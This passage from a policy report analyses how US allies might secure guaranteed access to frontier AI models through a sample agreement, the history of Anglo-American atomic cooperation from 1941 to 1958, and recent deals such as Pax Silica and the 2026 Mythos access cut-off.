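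> 2. Each month, a joint panel will test the strongest model in use inside each leading American company, whether or not the company has released it. Each government will appoint one member, and those two will choose a third.
> 3. A model meets the trigger if it completes at least half of a fixed, secret set of research tasks that would each take a skilled person a week. The trigger is also met if a company or the US government refuses a test or delays it by 30 days.
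> 4. Within 30 days of the trigger, the United States will give the users in paragraph 1 access to the strongest model in use inside any leading American company.
> 5. Every six months from signature, the United States will place a working copy of the best American model then on sale on servers that the ally controls. The ally may keep and run these copies even if the agreement ends.
> 6. The ally will supply the agreed equipment and electricity in monthly instalments. It may stop if the United States misses an obligation.
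> 7. The ally may leave after three years on six months' notice. The United States may suspend paragraphs 1 and 4 for up to 90 days, once every two years, by paying a fixed sum from a deposit held in the ally's country.
> 8. Otherwise, the agreement continues until both governments agree to change or end it.

Paragraph 5 would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Companies would worry about the copies being stolen, and Washington would lose the ability to switch them off, which is why the ally would want them.

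### Who measures the trigger?

If the panel tested only models on sale, a company could secretly build a model that passed the threshold and use it for months before the ally knew. Paragraph 2 therefore covers unreleased models. METR already has some access of this kind, but its reports can appear months late and without the evidence that companies redact. The panel would need a right to report to both governments at once.

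Even with monthly tests, the ally can wait two months for access. If a company starts using a model just after a test, the next test could be a month away, and providing access could take another month. With an average warning time of 7.5 months, the ally's leverage has a 77% chance of lasting two months. With tests every three months and 60 days to provide access, the delay could reach five months, and the chance would fall to 51%.

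A company could also show the panel a weaker model and hide its best one. The panel could check the company's computing records for signs of this, but it might miss them. Counting a refusal as a trigger at least prevents Washington from avoiding its obligations by cancelling tests. Washington could still ignore those obligations, but the ally would know within 30 days that something was wrong and could stop its deliveries while they still mattered.

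The threshold of half of all week-long tasks is also a guess. OpenAI's agents already finish about a third of the delegated tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The threshold is much higher than that, but it may not be far off. The ally should press for a lower one, because it loses its protection if the trigger comes too late, whereas the United States only has to share a model sooner than it wanted if the trigger comes too early.

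### The clause in three futures

Suppose the clause promises the ally 0.40, as in the earlier example. If no shift comes, the ally leaves after three and a half years and bargains for 0.50. It has paid its monthly instalments for nothing, but it keeps the copies of the models.

After a moderate shift, the ally could get 0.30 on its own. The United States would gain 0.10 and lose 0.25 by breaking the agreement, so it provides the access. The escape clause also lets an administration under pressure suspend that access briefly without abandoning the agreement.

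After a decisive shift, the outcome depends on how much the stored copies are worth to the ally. If they are worth 0.05, the ally would have 0.10 without American cooperation. The United States then breaks the agreement, because it would save 0.30 and lose only 0.25 by doing so. The ally is left with 0.10, and its average over the three futures is 0.38, so it should give up at most 0.05 for the clause.

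If the copies are worth 0.10, the ally would have 0.15 without American cooperation. Breaking the agreement would now save the United States 0.25, no more than it would lose by doing so, so under the rule in the example it keeps its promise. The ally then gets 0.40 even after a decisive shift. The ally's average rises to 0.44, and it should be willing to give up as much as 0.11.

Slightly better copies can therefore more than double the value of the agreement, because they also reduce what the leader gains by breaking it. But if a decisive lead cut what the leader would lose by breaking the agreement from 0.25 to 0.10, the copies would have to be worth 0.25 to have the same effect. They would also become outdated quickly in a fast takeoff.

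## Britain and the atomic bomb, 1941 to 1958

The calculations so far have had to assume how a leader treats an ally it no longer needs. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a real example. British research was ahead of America's in 1941, but by the end of 1942 American officials thought they could manage without British help. Churchill then signed two secret agreements with Roosevelt to protect Britain's position. By 1948 Britain had lost most of what the agreements promised, and full cooperation did not return until 1958.

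### Ahead in 1941, behind in 1942

In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 could make an enormously powerful bomb. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, took up the idea and in July 1941 reported on how to build one. By September, Churchill and the chiefs of staff had agreed to go ahead as fast as possible. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

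On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill offering to work together, and suggested that they correspond or talk about the Maud Committee's subject. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, says that Churchill agreed in December, but Brown finds that the British had no enthusiasm for a joint project. Churchill seems to have agreed to talk without wanting a joint project.

Brown blames this coolness on overconfidence. The British thought they were ahead in the science and did not face up to what the factories would cost. But Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, also had a strategic reason. Before anyone had built a plant for enriching uranium, he warned that whoever owned one could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". He advised against pressing the Americans to do the work because he did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.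 This report considers the same problem for allies in an AI power shift.

Britain's leverage in 1941 was mostly knowledge, which it was already giving away. The British passed the Maud report to Roosevelt's science advisers, and the physicist Mark Oliphant toured the United States to publicise it. Kimball says the report galvanised the Americans. Once they had read it, Britain could no longer ask for anything in return.

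In June 1942, Churchill and Roosevelt met at the President's home in Hyde Park and agreed to share everything, but wrote nothing down. On 30 July, less than ten months after Roosevelt's letter, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Britain did not have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium.

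The Americans had reached the same conclusion by the end of the year. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of 14 December 1942 between Roosevelt's two chief science advisers, James Conant and Vannevar Bush. Conant, who wrote it, argued that the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the war. He reasoned that telling Britain how to produce material for a bomb would not help, because Britain was not producing any.

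Conant also considered how Britain's side could respond. Canada might withhold heavy water, which would be a nuisance, or uranium ore, which would be more serious until the United States was sure of its own supplies. The British would be displeased, but Conant did not think they could call it unfair.

Conant's letter came four and a half months after Anderson's warning, and Britain did not get a signed agreement until nearly thirteen months after that warning. Britain therefore did most of its bargaining after its value to the project had collapsed.

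### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park note

In February 1943, Churchill complained that the American War Department was asking about British experiments while refusing to share any information about its own (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, 1943). In May, he arrived in Washington with studies of whether Britain could build a bomb alone. Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to honour the earlier promises, and the two leaders signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August. The table sets out its terms, taken from Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943).

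| Clause | What the two leaders agreed | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neither country will ever use the bomb against the other | Very little |
| 2 | Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent | Whether this binds later governments |
| 3 | Neither will give information to anyone else without the other's consent | The same |
| 4 | The US President will set the terms on which Britain shares in any post-war industrial or commercial benefits | Britain's share, which could be nothing |
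| 5 | A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian will oversee the work. Scientists on the same research will exchange information fully, but exchange on large plants will depend on "ad hoc arrangements" | How much Britain will learn about the plants |

On paper, Britain had gained a veto over the use of the American bomb. It had also given up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the President considered fair. The agreement had no end date, but its stated purpose was to finish the project quickly for the sake of safety "in the present War".

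Churchill knew the terms were weak. In a May 1944 minute to Cherwell, quoted by Kimball, he wrote that he was sure Britain could not get better terms and admitted that people might later judge him too trusting. But he did not fear that the Americans would cheat.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made full use of the wording on large plants. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Robert Norris explains that Groves had suitable ad hoc arrangements ready. Groves also showed the British a recent progress report. They were staggered by the scale of the American effort, because they had negotiated without knowing how far behind they were. The leading British physicist, James Chadwick, visited the plutonium works at Hanford only once. But British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, where they made major contributions to the bomb and learned a lot about plutonium.

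If Conant was right that the project did not need Britain, Roosevelt's reasons for signing are not obvious. Churchill's threat to proceed independently may have helped a little, although Anderson had already ruled out the necessary construction during the war. Roosevelt also valued Britain for other reasons. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial note* quotes Bush's record of a meeting in September 1944, at which Roosevelt spoke of the need to keep the British Empire strong and favoured complete exchange after the war. By then, Britain's leverage came from the wider alliance and Roosevelt's own views, and it might not last beyond the war or his presidency.

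That month, the two leaders also initialled a short note at Hyde Park. It provided for full collaboration on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, this open-ended term suited a weakening ally.

But hardly anyone in Washington knew about the note, which Brown says Roosevelt never disclosed to any member of the government. Bush had heard only Roosevelt's general views. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the note that a trusted officer had flown from London.

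### A veto that Britain did not use

The promise of mutual consent was tested in the summer of 1945. Churchill Archive's *Winston Churchill the atomic bomb* reports that British officials had learned through a back channel that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. By June, the Americans had chosen the first target without the British.

Washington still asked for Britain's consent to use the bomb, in a process that Hymans (2009) calls uneventful in *Britain and Hiroshima*. On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need to know its views. The main question was what form British consent should take. Churchill initialled the approval on 1 July and never took the matter to the Cabinet, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Three days later, the Combined Policy Committee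 noted that both governments had agreed to use the bomb against Japan (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1945).

The United States therefore kept this promise when doing so required no sacrifice. Nobody knows what Truman would have done if Churchill had refused. The Churchill Archive's account treats the request as a courtesy rather than an admission that Britain had a right to decide.

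### Why cooperation stopped in 1946

By August 1945, the war was ending and neither Roosevelt nor Churchill was in office. Clement Attlee, the new Prime Minister, went to Washington in November and signed a short memorandum with Truman and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, saying that all three wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They quickly disagreed about what this meant, as *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, shows.

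Attlee wanted help with the plutonium plants that Britain was planning to build. He argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would save it time. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a reactor.

Truman's reading had some support in the Quebec Agreement, which promised full exchange in research but not on large plants. But an American draft of a new agreement had used almost the same phrase for all the information each country's programme required, so Attlee had reason to think the Americans had changed their minds. By then, American officials were also worried about helping to build plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack.

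Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties. If the two governments had replaced the Quebec Agreement with a clearer text, they might have had to publish it while the United States was trying to negotiate international control of atomic energy. The British suggested recording new terms in the committee's minutes instead, but the American and Canadian members thought these would need registering too. The talks ended in April 1946 without an agreement.

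Congress then made most cooperation illegal. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control originally allowed some exchange of information with other countries. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project in Montreal, later went to prison. Brown says the scandal strengthened the opponents of any exchange, and Congress changed the relevant section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Senate approved the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In August, Truman signed the McMahon Act, under which passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty.

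Congress had not seen the Quebec Agreement. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a Wikipedia article, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known about the agreement. McMahon was being generous to a visiting ally, six years after the Act, and the reaction of senators who did find out casts doubt on his claim. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November 1947 meeting with Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who by then knew about Britain's veto. The State Department proposed scrapping the veto, and Vandenberg said he was well satisfied with the plan.

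Openness in 1943 might therefore have produced a stronger agreement or none at all. Senators might have accepted the exchange of information and rejected the veto. Secrecy let Churchill get terms that Congress would probably have refused, but it also meant Congress felt no obligation to keep them.

Kimball considers the McMahon Act more a symptom of the decline in relations than a cause. The historian Robin Edmonds noted that American records from 1945 to 1950 show no sign that Washington thought of Britain as a partner in leading the world. The spy scandal and Congress's ignorance explain why cooperation ended when it did. But in April, before either house had voted on the act, American officials had refused to give Britain what it wanted most.

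### Britain gives up its uranium

Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. In July 1946, the two governments had agreed to split new ore equally. By late 1947, Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American programme was short of ore. Washington reopened talks to obtain the British stockpile and to end the veto.

Vandenberg wanted to link the talks to Marshall Plan aid, which Britain badly needed. According to Forrestal, Vandenberg said he would have to propose conditions on the aid if the talks did not achieve the American aims. Canada didn't give Britain solid support. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told Congress that the Canadians sat on the British side of the table but spoke in favor of the American case in London.

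The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of the stockpile. By January 1948, they had accepted a *modus vivendi*, an interim arrangement that the three governments recorded in committee minutes rather than a treaty. The United States would get all the Belgian Congo's ore for two years and most of Britain's surplus. The arrangement also ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto. In return, Britain would receive information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed.

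Lovett told Congress that the terms on information were "heavily loaded in our favor". He had a reason to say so to that audience, but later events support him. Arneson reports that the United States consistently obtained most of the available ore while sharing less information than Britain wanted. When Britain asked for complete collaboration after the first Soviet test in 1949, the Americans already had what they wanted from the deal.

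Britain could have released its ore in instalments and stopped if the information did not arrive. But it might then have risked its Marshall aid, which mattered more to most British people than plutonium.

### A British bomb and a new agreement

Britain began planning to produce plutonium in September 1945. In January 1947, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The economic ministers were not at the meeting. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

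Britain's need for its own bomb must have looked greater in December 1950, when Attlee went to Washington after Truman seemed to suggest that he might use atomic weapons in the Korean War. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, records that Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word didn't make it any better.

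The next day, Truman and his advisers agreed on a weaker statement for the public communiqué. The Americans then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes, arguing that Truman had corrected it. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they sent to Washington.

Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952, less than six years after deciding to build one. The United States moved ahead again a month later by exploding a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and in 1954 Churchill's government decided to build one too.

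More spy cases had kept cooperation from resuming. In 1950, Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos and then led theoretical physics for the British programme, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected the next year.

Eisenhower took office in 1953 and came to think the McMahon Act was unreasonably strict on allies, but Brown finds few practical benefits for Britain over the next few years. By 1956, British bombers were entering service with atomic bombs, and the US Air Force decided to share some of its target plans. The Suez crisis then interrupted the talks.

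In the autumn of 1957, the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites, and American officials suddenly felt vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the new Prime Minister, wrote to his wartime friend Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" He proposed pooling their efforts. The two leaders soon issued a declaration promising a fresh start, and in 1958 their countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Brown calls their first durable nuclear arrangement.

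The timing suggests that American need mattered more than friendship, since Eisenhower had been sympathetic for years before Sputnik. Kimball gives some of the credit to Britain's own bomb, which made Britain a more useful partner. But the Soviet launches, the British weapons and Macmillan's diplomacy came close together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Britain remained dependent on the United States even then. In 1960, it decided to buy the American Skybolt missile, but Washington abandoned it in 1962, and Macmillan's government had to secure the submarine-launched Polaris system instead.

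### Would an earlier agreement have lasted?

Delay probably hurt Britain. Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, but in 1943 Churchill accepted whatever commercial share the US president thought fair. Waiting had little option value, because by mid-1942 Britain had mainly learned that it could not build the bomb alone, and Washington could see that too.

However, an agreement signed in 1941 would probably have run into the same trouble after the war, from the spy scandals, Roosevelt's death, and a Congress that wanted to keep the bomb American. A large plant in Canada, or more British engineers in the American plants, would have protected Britain for longer, because no later law could have taken those away. So the delay mostly deprived Britain of practical experience in 1942 and 1943.

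The parts of the agreement varied greatly in durability, the share of an agreement's protection that survives the shift. The promise to exchange information on plants was worth almost nothing after the war. The veto lasted on paper until 1948, but Britain never tested it. The knowledge British scientists gained at Los Alamos was still useful when Britain built its own plutonium bomb.

The vague terms all worked in America's favour, because the United States held the information and could decide what "full and effective" or "ad hoc" meant. Britain did better with the equal split of uranium, which the United States kept to for more than a year while its own programme ran short. Unlike the broad promises, this term was precise and partly enforceable, since Britain belonged to the joint body that bought the ore and could have made trouble over supplies.

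### How far the comparison with AI goes

The American lead in atomic weapons was large but short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, and the United States then needed allies against it. American bombers had been using British bases since the Berlin airlift of 1948. The shift in power was closer to the moderate shift in the earlier examples than to the decisive one. If an AI lead removed the leader's need for bases, materials and partners, an ally that waited might never get an agreement like the one Britain reached in 1958.

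Knowledge of the bomb was also easier to keep than access to AI. A physicist who came home from Los Alamos could remember how to design a bomb. A hospital that rents an American model learns much less about how to build one, and it loses the model if the company cuts off access. The stored copies in the sample clause would be more like the physicist's knowledge.

Secrecy should be less of a problem now. The bomb was a government project that most ministers and nearly all legislators knew nothing about, whereas private companies sell AI all over the world and governments announce their AI deals. Congress would know about an agreement with Britain or Japan and could vote on it. But Washington suspended Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 after three months, even though the deal was public.

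One case would not tell an ally whether to sign, even if AI were exactly like the bomb. Suppose a government thinks promises like Roosevelt's survive a large power shift either 70% or 30% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Its overall estimate is 50%. If it counts Quebec as a failure, the estimate drops to 42%. In the settle-or-wait example with a 50% chance of a timely warning, this lowers the most the ally should pay from 10.5 to 9.3. The agreement costs 10, so the ally should now wait. If the chance of a warning is only 20%, the limit falls from 13.2 to 11.3, and the ally should still settle.

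One failure can therefore change a close decision. But if the government also counts the 1958 agreement as a success, its estimate returns to 50%.

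## What allied governments have signed and been advised to do

In the autumn of 2025, Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a technology agreement with the United States. That December, all three joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. None of these documents requires the United States to supply anyone with an AI model.

### What the texts contain

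The table compares three documents. The White House published the first, the British memorandum, as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The second is the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). The third is the Pax Silica declaration, which is attached to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

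| | British memorandum | Japanese memorandum | Pax Silica declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First signed | 18 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | December 2025 |
| What the ally offers | Joint research, and help promoting American and British AI exports | Much the same, plus strict enforcement of controls on sensitive technology | Cooperation on supply chains, investment security and sensitive technology |
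| What the United States offers | Joint research, computing power for researchers, exchanges of staff between AI testing institutes | Joint research, cooperation between AI testing institutes | An effort to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology |
| Binding? | No | No | No |
| Takes effect | With progress on a wider trade deal | On signature | No date given |
| Exit | Written notice, 180 days by default | Written notice, 180 days by default | No exit clause |
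| What could outlast a decisive lead | Trained staff and shared data | Trained staff and shared research | Any factories or data centres built in the ally |

Washington suspended the British deal in December 2025 without having to give 180 days' notice. It relied on the condition about the wider trade deal, according to the American statement quoted in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). Washington's complaints were about Britain's digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods, none of which has much to do with AI research. The condition therefore let Washington ask for more after Britain had signed.

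*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal was still only partly restored by late October 2026. Talks had restarted by February but stalled over Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported in August that Britain might reconsider the tax after the Trump administration said the threat was "not a bluff". Kirkwood cites a report that ministers would replace the tax only once a global arrangement existed.

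If Britain gave up the tax to revive the memorandum, it would regain a document that does not guarantee it any models and that Washington could suspend again over another trade dispute. Parliament could reintroduce the tax, but Washington would probably threaten tariffs again.

Alongside the deal, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure, and have since abandoned some of it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) reports that Microsoft ended its contract for a planned supercomputer in Essex, where delays in connecting to the electricity grid threatened the project. If the delays were the reason, the failure was Britain's, which would show that an ally can lose a promised data centre without any change in US policy.

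Defence cooperation has fared better. In September 2026, the two governments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between Britain's Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's AI office. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), its work will include critical infrastructure protection and systems that both countries' forces can use together. Washington seems willing to separate military work from its disputes over food and tax, so Britain may have reason to seek access to models through defence channels.

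Japan's memorandum does not depend on a trade deal. On 11 December 2025, days before news broke that Washington had suspended Britain's deal, Japan and the United States signed a joint statement expressing satisfaction with their own science and technology memorandum. Unlike Britain, Japan agreed to enforce existing "protection measures" rigorously and to help strengthen those covering sensitive technologies. This probably means restricting what Japanese companies can sell to China. That would help preserve the American lead, but Japan would lose customers.

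McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that South Korea's technology deal isn't legally binding either. Seoul made its large commitments in a separate bargain over tariffs. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) lists $150 billion of Korean investment in shipbuilding and $200 billion of other investment. In return, the United States set a tariff of 15% on most Korean goods and agreed to reduce its tariffs on cars. South Korea could have offered that $350 billion for access to AI instead.

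### Pax Silica and its unwritten conditions

The declaration's signatories say they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't define "trusted partners" or specify any model, price or date. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

Countries have still been keen to join. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. Another 10 or more countries have signed only the looser AI Opportunity Statement, which had 35 signatories by then. Canada is not in Pax Silica, an omission mentioned by critics cited in Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, members get a "concierge" service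 for buying American AI, but foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the groups that will sell packages of American AI abroad.

No government has signed the more worrying condition, which appears in a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters reported the draft in August 2026, and Brookings discusses it. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Its immediate target is an AI organisation that China launched in July, but the draft never names China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover projects allies set up among themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

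If Washington enforced such a rule, allies would give up some option value in exchange for a promise of effort. In the earlier example of a sharing pact between the Netherlands and South Korea, a rule that prevented the pact would leave each country 0.05 worse off.

### Two weeks without Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Hürriyet Daily News), officials had found weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. Brookings says the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

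Six months earlier, Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed a declaration about access for trusted partners. They got no useful warning of the order, which, as Brookings describes it, treated a British hospital and a Chinese company alike. On 25 June, while the order was still in force, 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

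The next day, Washington let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) cites a Commerce Department letter that used almost the same phrase as the Pax Silica declaration, but the partners it referred to were American. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions.

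It is less clear which allied governments could use the model afterwards. Washington was still deciding which NATO members could have such models shortly before the July summit, and the dispute over British testing followed in September. An ally without a guarantee has access much of the time but cannot count on it in any particular month.

I would be careful about treating the June order as a broken promise. Washington had a plausible security reason, American customers lost access too, and the government later lifted the controls. A binding agreement would probably have contained a national security exception that officials could have used. A narrower promise, entitling allied hospitals and cyber defenders to regain access at the same time as American ones, might have helped more. They would then have known on 26 June that they were on the list.

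Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it had to cut off both, which gave Washington a reason to settle the matter quickly. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, Washington will be able to cut off only foreigners in its next such order, and Americans will have much less reason to complain. Allies that want to keep their access should therefore ask for a list of approved foreign users before companies build these checks.

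### Align with one superpower

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) sets out four options. A country can align, which means committing fully to American or Chinese technology in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It can instead specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, pool resources with similar countries, or hedge by mixing technology from several suppliers.

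Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. The Emirates stopped aiming for full technological independence. They used their money, energy and location to get a large investment in infrastructure and access to advanced models.

The paper describes alignment as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access over the long term. Britain and Japan have been aligned with the United States for decades but have obtained only statements of intent. Even the Emirates' bargain might not have helped in June 2026, because the order applied to foreign nationals in general.

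Chatham House advises countries to put more of the bargain in writing, including access guarantees and the conditions under which either side may suspend them. It also advises them to keep enough of their own engineers to run and evaluate foreign systems, and to use their energy, location and markets to secure concessions at the moment of alignment, when their position may be strongest.

This works well for ordinary political disputes. If Britain's memorandum had listed the permitted grounds for suspension, Washington would have found it more awkward to stop AI research over food standards. It works less well if Washington gains a decisive lead, because Washington could then ignore the list. The Emirates may be better placed than Britain in that case, because a leader whose AI research is already automated will still need electricity.

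### Keep a choice of suppliers

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would keep buying American AI but build enough shared capacity to switch suppliers if they had to. They would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where control of a system matters more than its price. They would cooperate with Pax Silica on supply chains and work separately on models, data and procurement.

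Governments could pay for much of this with money they already spend. The EU's public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to allied suppliers would create €20 billion of demand, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Guaranteed orders would also help companies borrow, as early aircraft orders did for Airbus.

The main difficulty is timing. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, aims to produce a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. The first gigafactories won't open until about mid-2028. Much of the programme will arrive too late if a decisive lead comes in the late 2020s, but well in time if it comes in the 2040s. Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so an American export ban could prevent it from starting.

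Brookings concedes most of this. It does not expect middle powers to catch up with American companies, five of which may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. It has the more modest aim of making it harder for one government to shut down essential services, for example by stockpiling processors and keeping downloadable models in reserve. I find the case for the stockpile convincing because it would be useful within months, and processors already stored in Japan would keep working after an export ban. The case for the larger industrial programme is weaker because the United States would have to tolerate it for years.

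Washington could also retaliate, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings advises allies to present the effort as a way to make supply chains more resilient, and not to treat their own chokepoints as leverage.

### Make factories that AI needs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), by Leicht and Ball, starts from the view that AI may change human affairs more than the Industrial Revolution did and is likely to upend every country's economic strategy. Its general advice is to concentrate on adopting AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* applies this to manufacturing, arguing that middle powers should modernise their factories with sensors and flexible production lines so that the factories work closely with the best models. Otherwise, Leicht warns,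 the United States will rebuild the same capacity at home and the allies will lose their leverage.

Leicht also wants governments to screen foreign investment aggressively, because American buyers see the future value of these factories before the countries that have them do. A government that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could lose its stake in the AI economy for decades. In a similar sale in 2014, Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind for over $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

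But a factory that relies on American models gives Washington another way to apply pressure. If access ended, a fully modernised plant might be worse off than an old-fashioned one. Tom Davidson of Forethought partly answers this concern in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, arguing that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more it costs AI companies to cut them off.

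The June order shows the limits of that reply. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its customers, but it cut them all off because the government told it to. Adoption protects an ally only if a cut-off would also hurt people Washington listens to. A Korean factory has some of this protection if it makes parts for American data centres, but almost none if it makes refrigerators for Korean homes.

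If Washington restricts access anyway, Leicht's fallback is for allies to build a frontier model together for about $500 billion. The five largest American spenders may invest more than that in nine months of 2026. Few allied governments have shown any willingness to spend this much, but this is the only option here that could replace American models altogether without relying on China.

### Press for access and limits now

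Davidson makes the boldest forecast of the four, that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and the United States might then produce 99% of the world's output. Until then, Davidson argues, Washington needs allies to help it stay ahead of China, and middle powers should use this need to demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could offer secure sites for data centres or buy large stakes in AI companies in exchange for guarantees.

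Davidson also proposes smaller steps towards the binding limits discussed earlier. Allies could ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These steps would not stop a determined superpower, but allies would give up little by taking them, and can do so before anyone agrees on whether superintelligence is coming.

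The plan depends on allies having an alternative, and Davidson sees China as the only one. If the United States refused access, Davidson argues, allies should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Washington probably wouldn't believe this threat. Suppose American models are worth 20 to Japan, American military protection is worth 50, and Chinese models could replace 15 of the 20. If Washington cut off the models, Japan would still have its protection. If Japan then turned to China, it would gain 15 but lose the protection worth 50.

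Davidson admits that the threat is far outside what governments would consider today, but expects this to change as they understand what losing access would mean for their security. In the example, the threat would become believable if protection without the best AI were worth less than 15. That could happen if AI came to dominate warfare, but by then the United States might no longer need Japanese equipment.

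A smaller threat is easier to believe. If Japan lost 5 by slowing its deliveries but had a good chance of restoring access worth 20, it would have a reason to slow them while staying in the alliance. Brookings would probably still object, because it thinks using chokepoints as pressure invites confrontation. I suspect Brookings is right about public threats but too cautious about quiet ones. Washington openly ties AI cooperation to food standards, so an ally that never attaches conditions to its own supplies gives up an advantage without getting anything in return.

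Allies would also have to act together. A commenter on the Forethought post asks whether middle powers would stay a bloc or form separate relationships with the United States. Britain, Japan and South Korea have each signed their own memorandum with the United States, which suggests separate relationships. Each government might then worry that another will accept worse terms and take its place.

### Forecasts, trust and the answer to a threat

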